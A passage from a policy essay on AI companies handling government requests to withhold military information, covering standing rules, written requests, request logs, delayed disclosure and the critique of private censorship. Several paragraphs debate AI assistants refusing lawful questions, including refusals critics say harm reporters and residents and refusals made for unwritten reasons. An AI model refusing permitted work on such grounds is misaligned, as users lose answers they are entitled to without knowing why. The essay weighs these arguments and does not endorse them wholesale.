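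The satellite companies' experience supports the opposite view, since the restrictions they accepted extended as far as Gaza. An AI company could grant an equally broad request, and people would be less likely to notice. A company that accepts requests from the US government will also have to explain why it refuses them from the Indian or Turkish government.

A good standing rule would make most official requests to withhold information unnecessary. If an assistant already withholds the current positions of all forces, an official gains nothing by asking it to withhold one ship's position tonight. The company can decline the request without endangering the crew or changing its assistant's answers. The remaining requests would mostly concern particular leaked documents or details the rule doesn't cover.

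In these cases, the company could require a written request that names the responsible official, the details to withhold, the expected harm and an end date. The Open Society Justice Initiative notes that under the Tshwane Principles, a government must prove that a restriction is necessary. Transparency International Defence & Security (2021), which campaigns against corruption in the defence sector, wants defence institutions to publish their rules for withholding information, with clear tests for harm and the public interest. An AI company could apply the same tests to those institutions' requests.

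The list of harms that justify withholding information would need to be short. Transparency International Defence & Security's *Balancing act* lists loss of life and serious damage to military capability as legitimate reasons for secrecy, but also threats to trade secrets or a state's economic stability. Those reasons may make sense for a ministry's own files, but if an AI company accepted them all, an official could ask it to hide almost any bad news about a war.

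Some officials would object to a log of requests, since anyone who stole it would have a list of coming operations. The company could reduce this risk by recording as little as possible and storing the log separately from the systems that run its assistant. Without a log, neither the company's directors nor a court could later check whether staff had agreed to withhold too much.

The company could publish each request when the operation ended, or after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, if none took place. It might need to withhold a name or method that was still sensitive, but it could nearly always disclose that a government had asked, what kind of information the request covered and whether the company had agreed.

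The Tshwane Principles give some support to disclosure by private companies. According to the Open Society Justice Initiative, the public's right to government information extends to private bodies that perform public functions or receive public funds, which might include a developer with military contracts. But the Principles are not binding, and a company that published its log might lose business to competitors that didn't. Governments could prevent that by requiring every developer to publish on the same terms.

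### The charge of private censorship

Some defenders of free expression would reject all of these rules except the first. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for free expression, has written about how hard it is to protect once governments invoke national security. It is concerned with states, but the argument extends to companies that voluntarily censor for them. A government that censors the press can be taken to court, but a user whose assistant withholds an answer has no judge to appeal to and often no way of knowing what is missing.

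These critics also have a good argument against the newspaper comparison, which is that an assistant helps a person think, whereas an editor decides what to print. An assistant that refuses to combine a ferry notice with a tide table is more like a librarian who won't let a reader open two books at once. Both documents are public, and the reader is entitled to draw the conclusion. The critics can add that nobody has publicly shown that an assistant gave away a military operation, while the rule would start to harm reporters and residents the day a company adopted it.

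Supporters can reply that an AI company is free to decline to calculate the hour of a raid, just as an editor is free to decline to print it, and that neither is censoring anyone. The user still has the two documents and can draw the conclusion without help. The lack of a proven case is also weak reassurance, because an army that learned of a raid from a chatbot would have good reason to keep that secret.

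This reply works better for one small company than for a few large ones that adopt the same rule. If most people research the news through a few assistants, a joint decision by their developers begins to resemble a law that no legislature passed. The rule is more acceptable if it is narrow and its wording is public, so that a user who gets no answer knows why and can look elsewhere.

The critics would prefer a company to have no special rule, but its model would still refuse some military questions, for reasons the company has not written down and may not know. To avoid private censorship completely, the company would have to promise that its assistant will answer any lawful question, including one about where a particular convoy is tonight. Some critics would accept that. The rest already favour a rule, and they disagree with its supporters about how narrow it should be.

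A company could meet part of the objection by letting users challenge refusals. After an operation, an independent reviewer could look at a sample of the questions the company's assistant had declined and publish how many of the answers would have helped an opponent. If hardly any would have, the company would have good reason to narrow or drop the rule.
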